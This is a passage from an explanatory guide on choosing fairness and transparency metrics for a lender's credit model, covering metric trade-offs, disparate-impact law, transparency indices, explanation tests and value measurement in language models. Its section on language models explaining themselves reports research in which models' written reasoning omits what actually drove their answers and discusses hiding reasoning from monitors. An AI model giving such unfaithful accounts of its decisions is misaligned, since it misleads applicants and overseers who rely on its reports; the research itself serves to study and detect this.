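The first factor, p/(1 − p), depends only on the applicants and is 2.33 for group A and 1 for group B. If the true positive rate and the precision were the same in both groups, group A's false positive rate would have to be 2.33 times group B's. The false positive rates could also be equal only if the base rates were equal or the model made one kind of decision without error, such as never approving anyone who would default.

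Suppose the lender improves the model for group B, so that it approves 114 people who would default instead of 200, and still approves the same 1,600 who would repay. Group B's precision rises to 93.3%, the same as group A's. But its false positive rate falls to 5.7%, so the gap in false positive rates grows from 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points.

The lender could instead equalise the false positive rates by approving 267 people in group B who would default. The model would then satisfy equalised odds, but group B's precision would drop to 85.7%. The impact ratio would still be only 0.78.

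Demographic parity would require 600 more approvals in group B if decisions for group A stayed the same. Only 400 of the people refused in group B would repay, so at least 200 of the new borrowers would default. If the lender also wanted to keep equal opportunity, it could not approve any more people who would repay, so all 600 new borrowers would default.

### Three replies

One approach is to choose the metric based on which mistake does more harm. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) favours equal opportunity where false negatives are the main worry, because that metric gives a meaningful guarantee and is still easy to satisfy. In lending, a false negative means refusing someone who would have repaid, and who may now be unable to buy the car she needs for work. With a tool that predicts reoffending, a false positive may keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended,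 so the false positive rate matters more.

False positives can do serious harm in lending too. Someone who defaults on a small loan may lose access to credit for a few years, while someone who defaults on a mortgage may lose her home. The more a default harms the borrower, the stronger the case for equalised odds.

Another reply is to relax one of the conditions. The proof rules out exact equality, but a small gap may be tolerable, and its size depends on how far apart the base rates are. If group B's base rate were 68%, and both groups had a true positive rate of 80% and a precision of 93.3%, the false positive rates would be 13.3% for group A and 12.1% for group B, a difference few people would object to. With base rates of 70% and 50%, the lender has to accept a larger gap in at least one metric and say which.

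The lender can also ask why the base rates differ. If group B has been paying higher interest, some of its members may have defaulted on loans they could have repaid on group A's terms, and cheaper loans could narrow the gap. Or the lender may count a payment that arrives five days late as a default, and more people in group B may have irregular paydays. The repayment records would then be wrong, along with every measure that relies on them.

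Equal opportunity can't reveal either problem because it is calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct. A gap in approval rates at least gives someone a reason to look for a cause. The lender may reply that it can't undo inequality in the wider economy, and that lending to people who then default harms them. That is a good argument against forcing approval rates to match, but not against changing the interest rate or payment date.

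### Refused applicants and missing outcomes

Once the model makes real decisions, the lender can observe repayment only among the applicants it approves. If group B's applicants were the same as in the test, the lender would know that 1,600 repaid and 200 defaulted, but not whether the 2,200 it rejected would have repaid.

The true positive rate is 1,600 divided by the sum of 1,600 and the number of refused applicants who would have repaid. That number could be anything from 0 to 2,200, so the rate could be from 42% to 100%. For group A the range is 58% to 100%. No one can therefore tell from ordinary records whether the lender is providing equal opportunity or discriminating heavily against either group. An analyst who calculates the rate from borrowers alone will get a misleading 100% for both groups, because everyone known to have repaid was approved.

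The false positive rate has the same problem. A lender can calculate approval rates immediately, and precision once its loans have been repaid or have defaulted. A lender that tracks whatever its records allow will end up measuring demographic parity and predictive parity, even if it thinks equal opportunity matters most.

There are several ways to fill the gap, all of them imperfect:

- **Approve some refused applicants at random.** If the lender approved 5% of those the model refuses, it would lend to 120 more people in group A and 110 in group B. On the test figures, about 42 and 20 of them would repay. Multiplying by 20 gives 840 and 400, and therefore a true positive rate of 80% in each group, though results from so few people would be uncertain. The other 168 would default, which costs the lender money and may hurt them. Offering smaller loans would limit the damage, but people may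 repay a small loan when they could not have repaid a large one.
- **Look at loans from other lenders.** A credit agency may know how refused applicants repaid someone else. But people who found another lender may be better risks than those who didn't, and they may have borrowed on different terms.
- **Compare loan officers.** If staff decide borderline cases and receive them at random, the more lenient officers will approve some people whom stricter ones would refuse. Their repayments give evidence about borderline applicants, but not about those the model refuses outright.
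- **Estimate the missing outcomes.** Analysts can assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with similar records. This is cheap, but if loan officers noticed something that the records leave out, the assumption may be false.

The test set has a milder form of the problem because it includes only people who received a loan under the old procedure. If the loan officers were harder on group B, the test set is missing the creditworthy people they refused, and the 80% figure may overstate how well the model would treat such people.

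### Missing group data and small groups

The lender also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, but the law may restrict what it can ask. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The topics listed in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* include limits on collecting protected information, self-testing, and data that some lenders must collect for monitoring. In May 2026 the CFPB cut the data that small-business lenders must report, removing reasons for denial and the finer categories of race and ethnicity.

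EU data protection law treats ethnicity as sensitive data and generally forbids processing it without a specific legal ground. The AI Act allows developers to process such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, under strict conditions.

Where the law allows, the lender can ask applicants to state their group voluntarily after the decision, and store the answers separately from their files. Some will decline, and they may differ from those who answer. The lender can instead infer the group from details such as surname and address, but this can make a gap between groups look smaller than it is.

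Suppose this method assigns 1,000 people from each group to the other group, and the errors are unrelated to the model's decisions. The group labelled A then contains 5,000 people with an approval rate of 60% and 1,000 with a rate of 45%, which averages 57.5%. The group labelled B averages 48.75%. The impact ratio appears to be 0.85 when it is really 0.75. Errors that are related to the decisions could distort the ratio in either direction, so the lender should check the inferred groups against a sample of people who have stated their group.

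Even correct labels can hide a problem if the lender looks at one characteristic at a time. Suppose both groups are half men and half women, with these approval rates:

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Group B | 55% | 35% | 45% |
| Both groups | 55% | 53% | 54% |

Men in group B are approved at little more than half the rate of men in group A, and this difference accounts for the whole gap between the groups. Comparing men with women would reveal almost none of it.

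The lender can't check every combination, because the groups become too small. Two groups, two sexes, five age bands and ten regions make 200 combinations, with an average of 50 test applicants each. In a group of 50, one decision changes the approval rate by two percentage points. It is better to choose a few combinations in advance, on the advice of applicants and staff who know where trouble is likely, and to combine several months of data. When a group is still too small for a meaningful rate, someone can read the files.

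### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact on the less favoured group, so the lender's ratio of 0.75 would fail. A California advisory committee devised the rule for hiring in the early 1970s, and four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

The agencies used the four-fifths threshold as a rule of thumb, not as a definition of discrimination. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people. Many developers have since adopted 0.8 as a general pass mark for fairness, which gives it more authority than the Guidelines did.

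The lender could reach a ratio of 0.8 by approving 120 more people in group B. It could also approve 225 fewer in group A, but that would help nobody in group B. The ratio would be the same either way, so the lender should always publish the two approval rates as well.

The rule is also easy to pass when most people are approved. With approval rates of 96% and 90%, the ratio is 0.94, which passes comfortably. Yet the refusal rates are 4% and 10%, so people in the second group are two and a half times as likely to be refused. The lender should also compare refusal rates if refusals are rare but harmful.

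### Disparate-impact law in the United States

The impact ratio matters legally in the United States because of *disparate impact*, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms one group more than another without good reason, even if the harm is unintentional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional steps in an employment case: workers show that a specific policy causes a significant disparity, the employer shows that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, and the workers can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. A low impact ratio therefore helps workers with the first step but doesn't decide the case.

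Federal policy has turned sharply against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told agencies to eliminate it as far as possible. A year later, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise such liability. The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

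The CFPB's rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the Act. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community lenders and developers sued to overturn the rule. Their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), argues that the rule abandons protections against discrimination that persists. Their suit was the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

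Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act. According to NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Act covers disparate impact. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed withdrawing its own disparate impact regulations. The department argued that courts should settle these questions, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). Withdrawing the regulations would not overturn the Court's decision.

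In hiring, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the federal source of the four-fifths rule. The Justice Department has called the Commission's guidelines unconstitutional, partly because it thinks they pressure employers to consider race. However, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that the Civil Rights Act itself makes employers liable for disparate impact, so workers and state agencies can still sue.

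Some states are moving the other way. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover lending. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025) reports that they include guidance on AI. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that New Jersey courts had applied the disparate-impact test for at least 20 years, and that federal law generally does not override state fair lending laws. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block the rules, claiming that they push lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

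The Association's complaint raises a problem for anyone who finds a gap. A model can satisfy equalised odds by using each applicant's group, for example with a lower cut-off for group B. In lending, that could itself be unlawful discrimination if the groups differ by race or sex. A safer approach is to find which inputs produce the gap and test replacements that predict repayment about as well without using anyone's group. For instance, if time at an address counts against people who rent, a record of rent payments might be a better input.

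### Indirect discrimination in EU law

EU law calls the equivalent doctrine *indirect discrimination*, and it remains in force. It covers a neutral-looking rule or practice that puts people of one ethnic origin or sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation has a legitimate aim and pursues it by appropriate and necessary means. The race and sex directives both apply to services offered to the public, including loans.

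EU anti-discrimination law has no four-fifths rule. In 1999, in a case about protection from unfair dismissal, the EU's Court of Justice considered a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could meet, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period. A lender in the EU should therefore keep its figures from year to year, even when each year's gap looks minor.

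The AI Act classes assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except for fraud detection. It will require developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't prescribe a fairness metric or a minimum ratio.

### Choosing one or two measures

The law leaves most of the choice to the lender, which can make it in six steps:

1. Describe each mistake the model can make and who suffers from it. Ask applicants from both groups, including some who were refused.
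2. Decide how far to trust the recorded outcomes. If unequal terms or bad records may have shaped them, give approval rates more weight.
3. Find out which data will exist after launch, and set aside money to collect what is missing.
4. Check the law for each product and each place where the lender operates.
5. Choose a main measure before seeing the results, and add a second one if the first would miss something important.
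6. Calculate the other measures anyway, and record the results and the reasons for not choosing them.

The order matters because anyone who has seen the results can pick the measure that looks best. The lender could truthfully advertise that creditworthy applicants have an 80% chance of approval in both groups, and never mention the impact ratio. Fortunately, it wrote its two fairness criteria before it had any results, and they lead to equal opportunity and the impact ratio. Its record might look like this:

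| Measure | Test result (A, B) | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 80%, 80% | Main measure | Wrongful refusal is the mistake that most concerns applicants; random approvals will supply the missing outcomes |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | Second measure | Available every month, and management must justify any gap |
| Equalised odds | False positive rates of 13.3%, 10% | Not a target | Management accepts this gap, but will reconsider if defaults start to cost borrowers more |
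| Predictive parity | 93.3%, 88.9% | Not a target | A stricter cut-off for group B could close the gap, but would refuse more people who would repay |
| Individual fairness | Not yet tested | Occasional check | Nobody has agreed on which applicants count as similar |

The record should also state why management accepts an approval rate for group B that is 15 percentage points lower. Management currently justifies this by the difference in repayment. If the lender later finds that higher interest caused much of that difference, the justification fails, and the lender should change its loan terms before relying on equal opportunity again.

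## Choosing transparency metrics

The lender already tracks one transparency figure, the share of refusals it sends with reasons. But a letter can arrive on time and still give the wrong reason, confuse the applicant or leave her with no idea what to do next. "Transparency" covers four separate questions, and each needs its own indicator:

| Question | Indicator for the lender | What a good result leaves open |
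|---|---|---|
| Is the information disclosed? | Every refused applicant gets a letter with reasons | Whether the reasons are true |
| Is the explanation true to how the system decides? | Changing the factor named in the letter changes the decision | Whether applicants understand it |
| Do the people concerned understand it? | Refused applicants can name the main reason | Whether they can do anything about it |
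| Can they act on it? | Applicants can spot a mistake and get it corrected | Whether the rule behind a correct refusal is fair |

The lender will find fewer published measures for the last two questions. Only 54 of the 167 transparency measures that Rismani and colleagues collected assess how people interact with a system's output.

### Checklists for disclosure

The usual disclosure metric is a checklist of what ought to be available, scored by the share of items found. For AI models, the obvious place to look is the *model card*, a document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, training and limits. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed the documentation of 32,111 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found the cards unevenly informative.

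Model cards are also hard to compare. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) counted 947 different section names in 100 model cards, and information about usage alone appeared under 97 of them. Their checklist has eight weighted sections. Three language models read what a developer has published and label each item as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3, so a company could afford to repeat it with every release.

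The total depends heavily on what is on the list. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the marks to safety evaluations and critical risks, such as help with cyberattacks, and scored the developer xAI at about 80%. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives about a third of its marks to training data, computing power and other inputs, scored xAI at 14 out of 100. They did not assess the same xAI models, but either total alone gives a badly incomplete picture of the company.

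Even a full set of documents may not help someone understand a single decision. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found no information on explainability in any of the model cards it examined. If the lender bought a model with an excellent model card, it would still have to work out for itself why the model refused a particular applicant.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of an index of companies that develop *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes/no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use and effects. For example, a company can earn a point for disclosing the size of its training data or its policy on protecting whistleblowers.

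Two researchers score each indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then submit corrections, which raised their scores by an average of almost ten points.

The final average was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Every company published its terms of use, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model solved the test problems or reproduced answers from its training data.

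The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but the typical company's score fell by less. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The researchers also became stricter. A company could once earn a point for a description as vague as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for. The set of companies changed too. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average score fell by only about six points, with IBM up 31 and the French company Mistral down 37.

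Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that provided its computing power. If the lender revises its checklist, it should score the same batch of letters on both the old and new versions to separate changes in the letters from changes in the checklist.

A company's score also depends on who compiles its report. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The seven that did averaged 54 points. The researchers searched public sources for six other companies, which averaged 25. The gap was much smaller (4.6 points to 3.5) on six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as a change log. So part of the difference is probably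 due to companies disclosing information in their reports that outsiders couldn't have found. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it, which is fair to the company but still leaves the public without the information.

EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, criticized the first edition of the Index in 2023. It argued that the Index really measured how well a company documented a commercial product, and that firms could raise their scores by hiring people to write documents of little value. GPT-4 had scored 48 although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. The critics had an interest in the scores because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the scored models, or belonged to institutions involved in it.

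The 2025 edition addresses some of these objections. An evaluation now counts as reproducible only if the company releases the code and prompts. But every indicator still carries the same weight, so publishing terms of use adds as much to the score as releasing the model for anyone to download. EleutherAI's broader complaint, that the Index adds up disclosures regardless of what each is for, still applies, and readers can't tell from a total of 60 whether regulators, customers or researchers got what they needed.

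*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) acknowledged another limit, which is that it counts only public disclosure, not what companies tell governments or business customers. This limit matters more as companies share more information privately, a shift that Partnership on AI describes with some concern in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). The lender would do best to keep a separate checklist for each audience, because publishing some of what a regulator needs would be unwise.

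### Testing whether an explanation is true

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the system actually reached its decision, and *plausible* if it sounds right to the reader. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations are dangerous because they give people a wrong picture of a system and can lead to unwarranted trust.

The lender can test a rejection letter by changing the factor it cites and running the model again. Suppose the model approves anyone who scores at least 0.60, and one applicant scores 0.52. The reason given in her letter is that she made three recent loan applications.

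1. A tester copies her file and changes the number of recent applications from three to none, leaving everything else alone.
2. The model scores the copy at 0.63, so the refusal becomes an approval.
3. As a control, the tester takes a fresh copy and changes something the letter doesn't mention, such as her time in her current job, to a level common among approved applicants. This copy scores 0.54 and is still a refusal.
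4. The tester repeats these steps for a random sample of letters, and compares how often each kind of change reverses the decision.

The test needs a control because almost any improvement would help an applicant who scored 0.59. If changing the named factor reverses 70% of decisions and changing the control factor reverses 65%, the factors named in the letters are hardly better than factors picked at random.

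A true explanation can fail this test. Suppose another applicant has three recent applications and a missed payment, and scores 0.40. Removing either the applications or the missed payment raises his score to about 0.50, and removing both raises it to 0.62. A letter that cites the recent applications is accurate but incomplete, because he would still be refused if only those were removed. The tester should record how far the score moves as well as whether the decision changes, and should try some changes in pairs.

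The choice of replacement value also affects the result. If the tester had reduced the first applicant's recent applications to one instead of none, her score might have reached only 0.58. The lender should set a rule for choosing replacement values before it sees any results. It should also avoid combinations that no real applicant would have, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job, because the model's scores for them may reveal little about how it scores real people.

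A more serious problem is that the test can give false reassurance, because it shows that the named factor mattered but not whether the letter left out other important ones. The first applicant's address might have lowered her score just as much as her recent applications did. To find out, the tester has to change factors that the letters don't mention, especially those that could stand in for membership of group A or B.

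### When a language model explains itself

Suppose the lender replaced its model with a language model that reads the application, decides and writes out its reasons. The reasons would be easy to read, but they might not show how the model decided.

Research from 2025 suggests that this would be a mistake. Anthropic's researchers traced the internal steps their model Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the one.

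Another Anthropic paper from that year, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used a version of the test that changes a factor. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Later models may do better or worse, so the lender would have to test its own model.

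Written reasoning is better evidence when a model can't do the task without it. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task was hard enough to require written intermediate steps, models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from someone monitoring those steps. A loan application with a dozen facts is probably too easy to require them, so the model could settle on a refusal first and then produce reasons that fit it.

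Readers are unlikely to notice the difference between an accurate explanation and a fluent but false one. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts that explained AI predictions, with and without a text by a language model. The text raised their self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. These ratings measure how people felt, so an equally fluent but false text might have had the same effect. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that language models' confident tone also makes people less likely to check what they read.

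The lender should treat a model's account of its own reasoning as a claim to test. If the model writes that a surname counted against someone, staff should investigate at once. An account that doesn't mention surnames is only weak evidence that they had no effect. The lender's partial test of individual fairness, which changes only the details that reveal an applicant's group, can show whether surnames affect the model's decisions. A tester can then check whether the model's reasons mention them.

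### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people whether they feel informed. A *comprehension test* asks them a question with a right answer, such as which factor counted most against them. A *prediction test* asks them what the model would do in another case, such as whether it would approve the same person with only one recent loan application.

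Sivaprasad (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, combined two of these. Participants read about a patient, picked the factors they thought had influenced a model's prediction of heart disease, and picked again after seeing an explanation. Asking twice lets researchers separate what participants learned from the explanation and what they would have guessed anyway. Participants also rated the statement "I understand how the model would behave for another patient", which measures only whether they think they could pass a prediction test.

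Researchers disagree about which test is better. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) defines objective understanding as the ability to predict what a model will do. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) objects that such tests do not directly establish whether people understood the explanation itself. Someone who hasn't read the explanation might still correctly predict that a model will refuse an applicant with no income. Refused applicants mainly need to understand their own case, so the lender should give them a comprehension test. A prediction test would suit its loan officers, who need to know when the model is likely to be wrong.

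How informed people feel can be a poor guide to either. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with 8,860 adults. Each participant looked at five invented credit applications and decided whether to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision, earning money for right answers. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of explanation:

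- a description of all the data available to the algorithm;
- a list of only the factors that mattered to the decision;
- a combination of the two;
- the same combination with the exact rule the algorithm had used.

People who learned more about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident that they could judge its decisions, but on average they judged them worse. If a lender had chosen between these explanations by asking customers how confident they felt, it would have picked a worse one. The participants only imagined they were applicants, and the algorithm was simplified, so the result may not carry over to real refusals. It is still good evidence that a lender can't use customers' confidence to measure how well they judge decisions, or the reverse.

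The same thing could happen with letters that tell people what would have to change for them to get a loan. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, people who saw this kind of explanation reported understanding their explanation less well than people who saw a list of influential factors. Yet this kind may be the most useful to someone who wants to apply again.

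If the lender wants both measures, it should ask for the rating first. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that people consistently rate their own understanding lower once they have to use it.

### The lender's 200 applicants

The lender draws a random sample of 200 refused applicants. All of them received a letter with reasons, so disclosure is 100%. The lender then asks them to give the main reason for the refusal in their own words, as in its test with outside readers. They can look at the letter while they answer, so the result does not depend on memory.

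Only 84 of the 200 get it right, or 42%. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 200) = 0.07

The true share among all refused applicants is therefore probably between 35% and 49%, and more than half of the people who get a letter can't name the reason for their refusal.

The share of applicants who were given reasons, 100%, would make a poor KPI on its own. It can't go up, and it would be the same whether the letters were as clear as possible or just mentioned an "insufficient score". It also counts the 116 applicants who couldn't name the reason as successes. The lender should keep the figure as a routine check, because anything below 100% means that someone got no reasons at all, but it should judge the letters by the 42% of applicants who could name the reason.

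The way the lender asks the question greatly affects the score. If it had offered four reasons to choose from, people who guessed would have been right about a quarter of the time, so a score of 42% would suggest that only about 23% knew the answer. The 42% may also be too high if the lender had to approach 500 people to get 200 answers, since people who struggle with official letters may be less willing to take part.

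Management will want to know whether the letters work equally well for both groups. Based on the test data, about 104 of the 200 would come from group A and 96 from group B. Each group's figure would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance, and a firm comparison would need a larger sample.

The wrong answers are the best guide to improving the letters. If most of the 116 name a minor factor from the second paragraph, the lender can move the main reason to the top. If most write "my credit score", the letter is probably too vague. A UK lender may also have a legal duty to do this testing, because the FCA's rules require firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications support good outcomes for customers.

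### Whether people can act on it

An applicant may understand her letter but still be unable to use it. The lender checks for this using test letters with deliberate errors, and an experiment by Belton and colleagues suggests two improvements.

The lender can plant different kinds of error in its test letters. In the experiment, some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its logic was flawed, such as ignoring a relevant fact. The description of all the available data helped people challenge flawed logic but made them worse at noticing incorrect data. If the lender tests its letters only with wrong entries, it may choose a format that makes flawed logic harder to challenge.

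The other is to mix in letters about correct decisions. If applicants challenge 60% of the faulty decisions but also 55% of the correct ones, the letters have done little to help them tell the two apart.

Once real applicants receive the letters, the lender can also use its record of correction requests and track people who followed their letter's advice and reapplied. If applicants were told that recent loan applications were the reason for refusal, waited six months, and were refused again for the same reason, the advice was wrong or the model has changed. Some reasons, such as a short credit history, leave applicants with little to do except wait. A letter can explain this clearly, so the lender shouldn't count it as a failure of explanation.

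### When more detail does harm

Belton and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why extra information made people's judgement worse. People may have overlooked errors because there was more to read. Or information about the algorithm's logic may have led them to check whether it had followed its rule instead of questioning the rule itself. This gives the lender grounds to put the main reason in a short letter, offer the rest on request, and then test whether people do better with the short version.

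Detail can also expose private information. The 2024 edition of the Index notes a tension between openness about training data and the privacy of people whose data it contains. The lender would face the same problem if it justified a refusal by showing an applicant the files of similar people who had defaulted. It could give her the default rate for such people instead, provided the group is large enough that nobody can identify its members.

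Companies often object that outsiders could exploit what they disclose, and this objection is easier to assess when they name a specific risk. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic declined to disclose information for 27 of the 100 indicators, using the same sentence about proprietary information each time. Google declined about as often, but for some indicators it gave a specific risk, such as that someone could use details of the training data to poison it. Both companies disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that indicator, so security concerns do not rule out all disclosure on sensitive subjects.

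The lender can apply the same standard to the factors it keeps secret by asking what applicants would do if they knew about each one. Applicants who learn that high debts count against them may pay some off, which makes them safer borrowers and benefits both them and the lender. But if they learn that the model gives higher scores to people who apply from a desktop computer, they can switch devices without becoming any more likely to repay. Keeping that factor secret would stop the gaming, but the applicants it counts against could then never challenge it. The lender would do better to find out whether the model can predict repayment about as well without it.

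## Measuring values in what language models say and do

Suppose the lender adds a chat assistant to its website, using a general-purpose language model to answer questions about loans and explain refusal letters. The assistant doesn't approve or refuse anyone, so it has no approval rates to compare between groups A and B. One applicant asks what a missed payment means, and another wants help with a complaint. Fairness might now mean telling both groups equally often that they can correct a wrong entry, and transparency might mean saying when a letter doesn't give enough detail to answer a question.

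The assistant can also answer the same question differently on a second try, or when the applicant is angry or has already asked five other things. The lender therefore needs indicators that cover many situations and wordings. It can give the model a questionnaire about values, test it against a written statement of intended behaviour, send it matched prompts, or classify what it says in real conversations.

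### Value questionnaires

The easiest method is to give the model a questionnaire that psychologists designed for people. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them. Their answers give a score for each of ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers match their choices. They collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice on matters such as careers, money and relationships. Two language models wrote possible actions for each post, each reflecting one of the ten values. Ten models then chose among four actions at a time and also completed the questionnaire.

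This gave two profiles for each model: how it scored the ten values and how often it chose each one. The average correlation between the two was only 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match. For the 47 people who did both tasks it was 0.41, so people show a gap too. Someone can care about benevolence in general and still choose the secure option when the question is about a pension. But a lender that wants to know what its assistant will advise would learn little from the questionnaire.

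Huang and colleagues also used five wordings of each prompt. Scores typically varied by 9.3% of their average on the questionnaire and by 2.5% in the dilemmas, so the questionnaire was also less stable. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calls consistency across versions with the same meaning *parallel-forms reliability*. It reports that trivial changes, such as extra spaces, can change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Although that figure concerns accuracy rather than values, it is a good reason never to rely on a single wording.

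Choosing from four options is still different from writing a reply. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary use by taking 104 real queries, each with five possible replies that earlier research had linked to particular values, and calculating how likely eight open models were to write each reply. They ranked the ten values by these probabilities and by questionnaire scores. The rankings from two versions of the questionnaire agreed well with each other (an average rank correlation of 0.74) but poorly with the ranking based on reply probabilities (0.31 and 0.28). In all eight models, power ranked higher by reply probability than on the longer questionnaire.

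One explanation is that questionnaire items make it obvious which value they are about, so a model can give the socially desirable answer. When Song and colleagues disguised the items, models' answers to items about the same value became less consistent. Their method only scores ready-made replies, which a model might never write. But people's questionnaire answers predicted which of those replies they identified with, so the two measures should partly overlap.

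*MindShift* (2025) gave models the MMPI, a clinical personality test, and concluded that the test is valid for language models. Most models answered related items about as consistently as people do (a Cronbach's alpha of around 0.8), but Song and colleagues' results suggest that a model can do this just by recognising what the items have in common. *MindShift* did find a narrower use for the MMPI, whose built-in check for contradictory answers identified models with untrustworthy results.

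The lender could use a questionnaire to notice changes. If a new version of the model gives very different answers, someone should investigate. To find out how the assistant treats applicants, the lender has to test it on questions about loans and have it reply at its usual length. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values models express in answers of different lengths and in different fields, and warns that results from value tests may not carry over to other uses.

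### Tests against a published specification

Some developers publish documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, that describe how they intend their models to behave. Testers can use statements in these documents as criteria for checking whether a model behaves as described.

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, automated this check for 16 models from six developers:

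1. Extract statements of intended behaviour from the developer's document. There were more than 100 in all.
2. Generate prompts designed to bring out the behaviour in each statement.
3. Collect the model's responses.
4. Have one of the same developer's models judge whether each response follows the statement.

Ahmed and colleagues found gaps of up to 20% between what developers had promised and what their models did, as judged by the developers' own models. A developer can't easily dismiss these failures by saying that a competitor's model misread its rules, because its own model was the judge. A pass is less informative, since the judge may have the same blind spots as the model it is judging. Ahmed and colleagues therefore present this kind of consistency as a minimum that any model should meet.

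A developer's document is also unlikely to cover everything the lender cares about, so the lender can write a short specification of its own, with statements such as "the assistant explains the reason in the letter but does not invent further reasons". It then needs several kinds of prompt to test each statement. One applicant might ask directly why she was refused, another might press for a guess, and a third might wrongly assume that his postcode was to blame.

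The prompts should test both halves of the statement. If every prompt tried to get the assistant to guess, an assistant that declined to discuss refusals at all would get a perfect score, because it would never invent a reason. But it would be useless to someone who needs help understanding her letter.

### Matched prompts

A tester can also send a model prompts that differ in one respect, such as the user's political leaning, and compare the replies. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The five prompts on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, with a neutral one in the middle.

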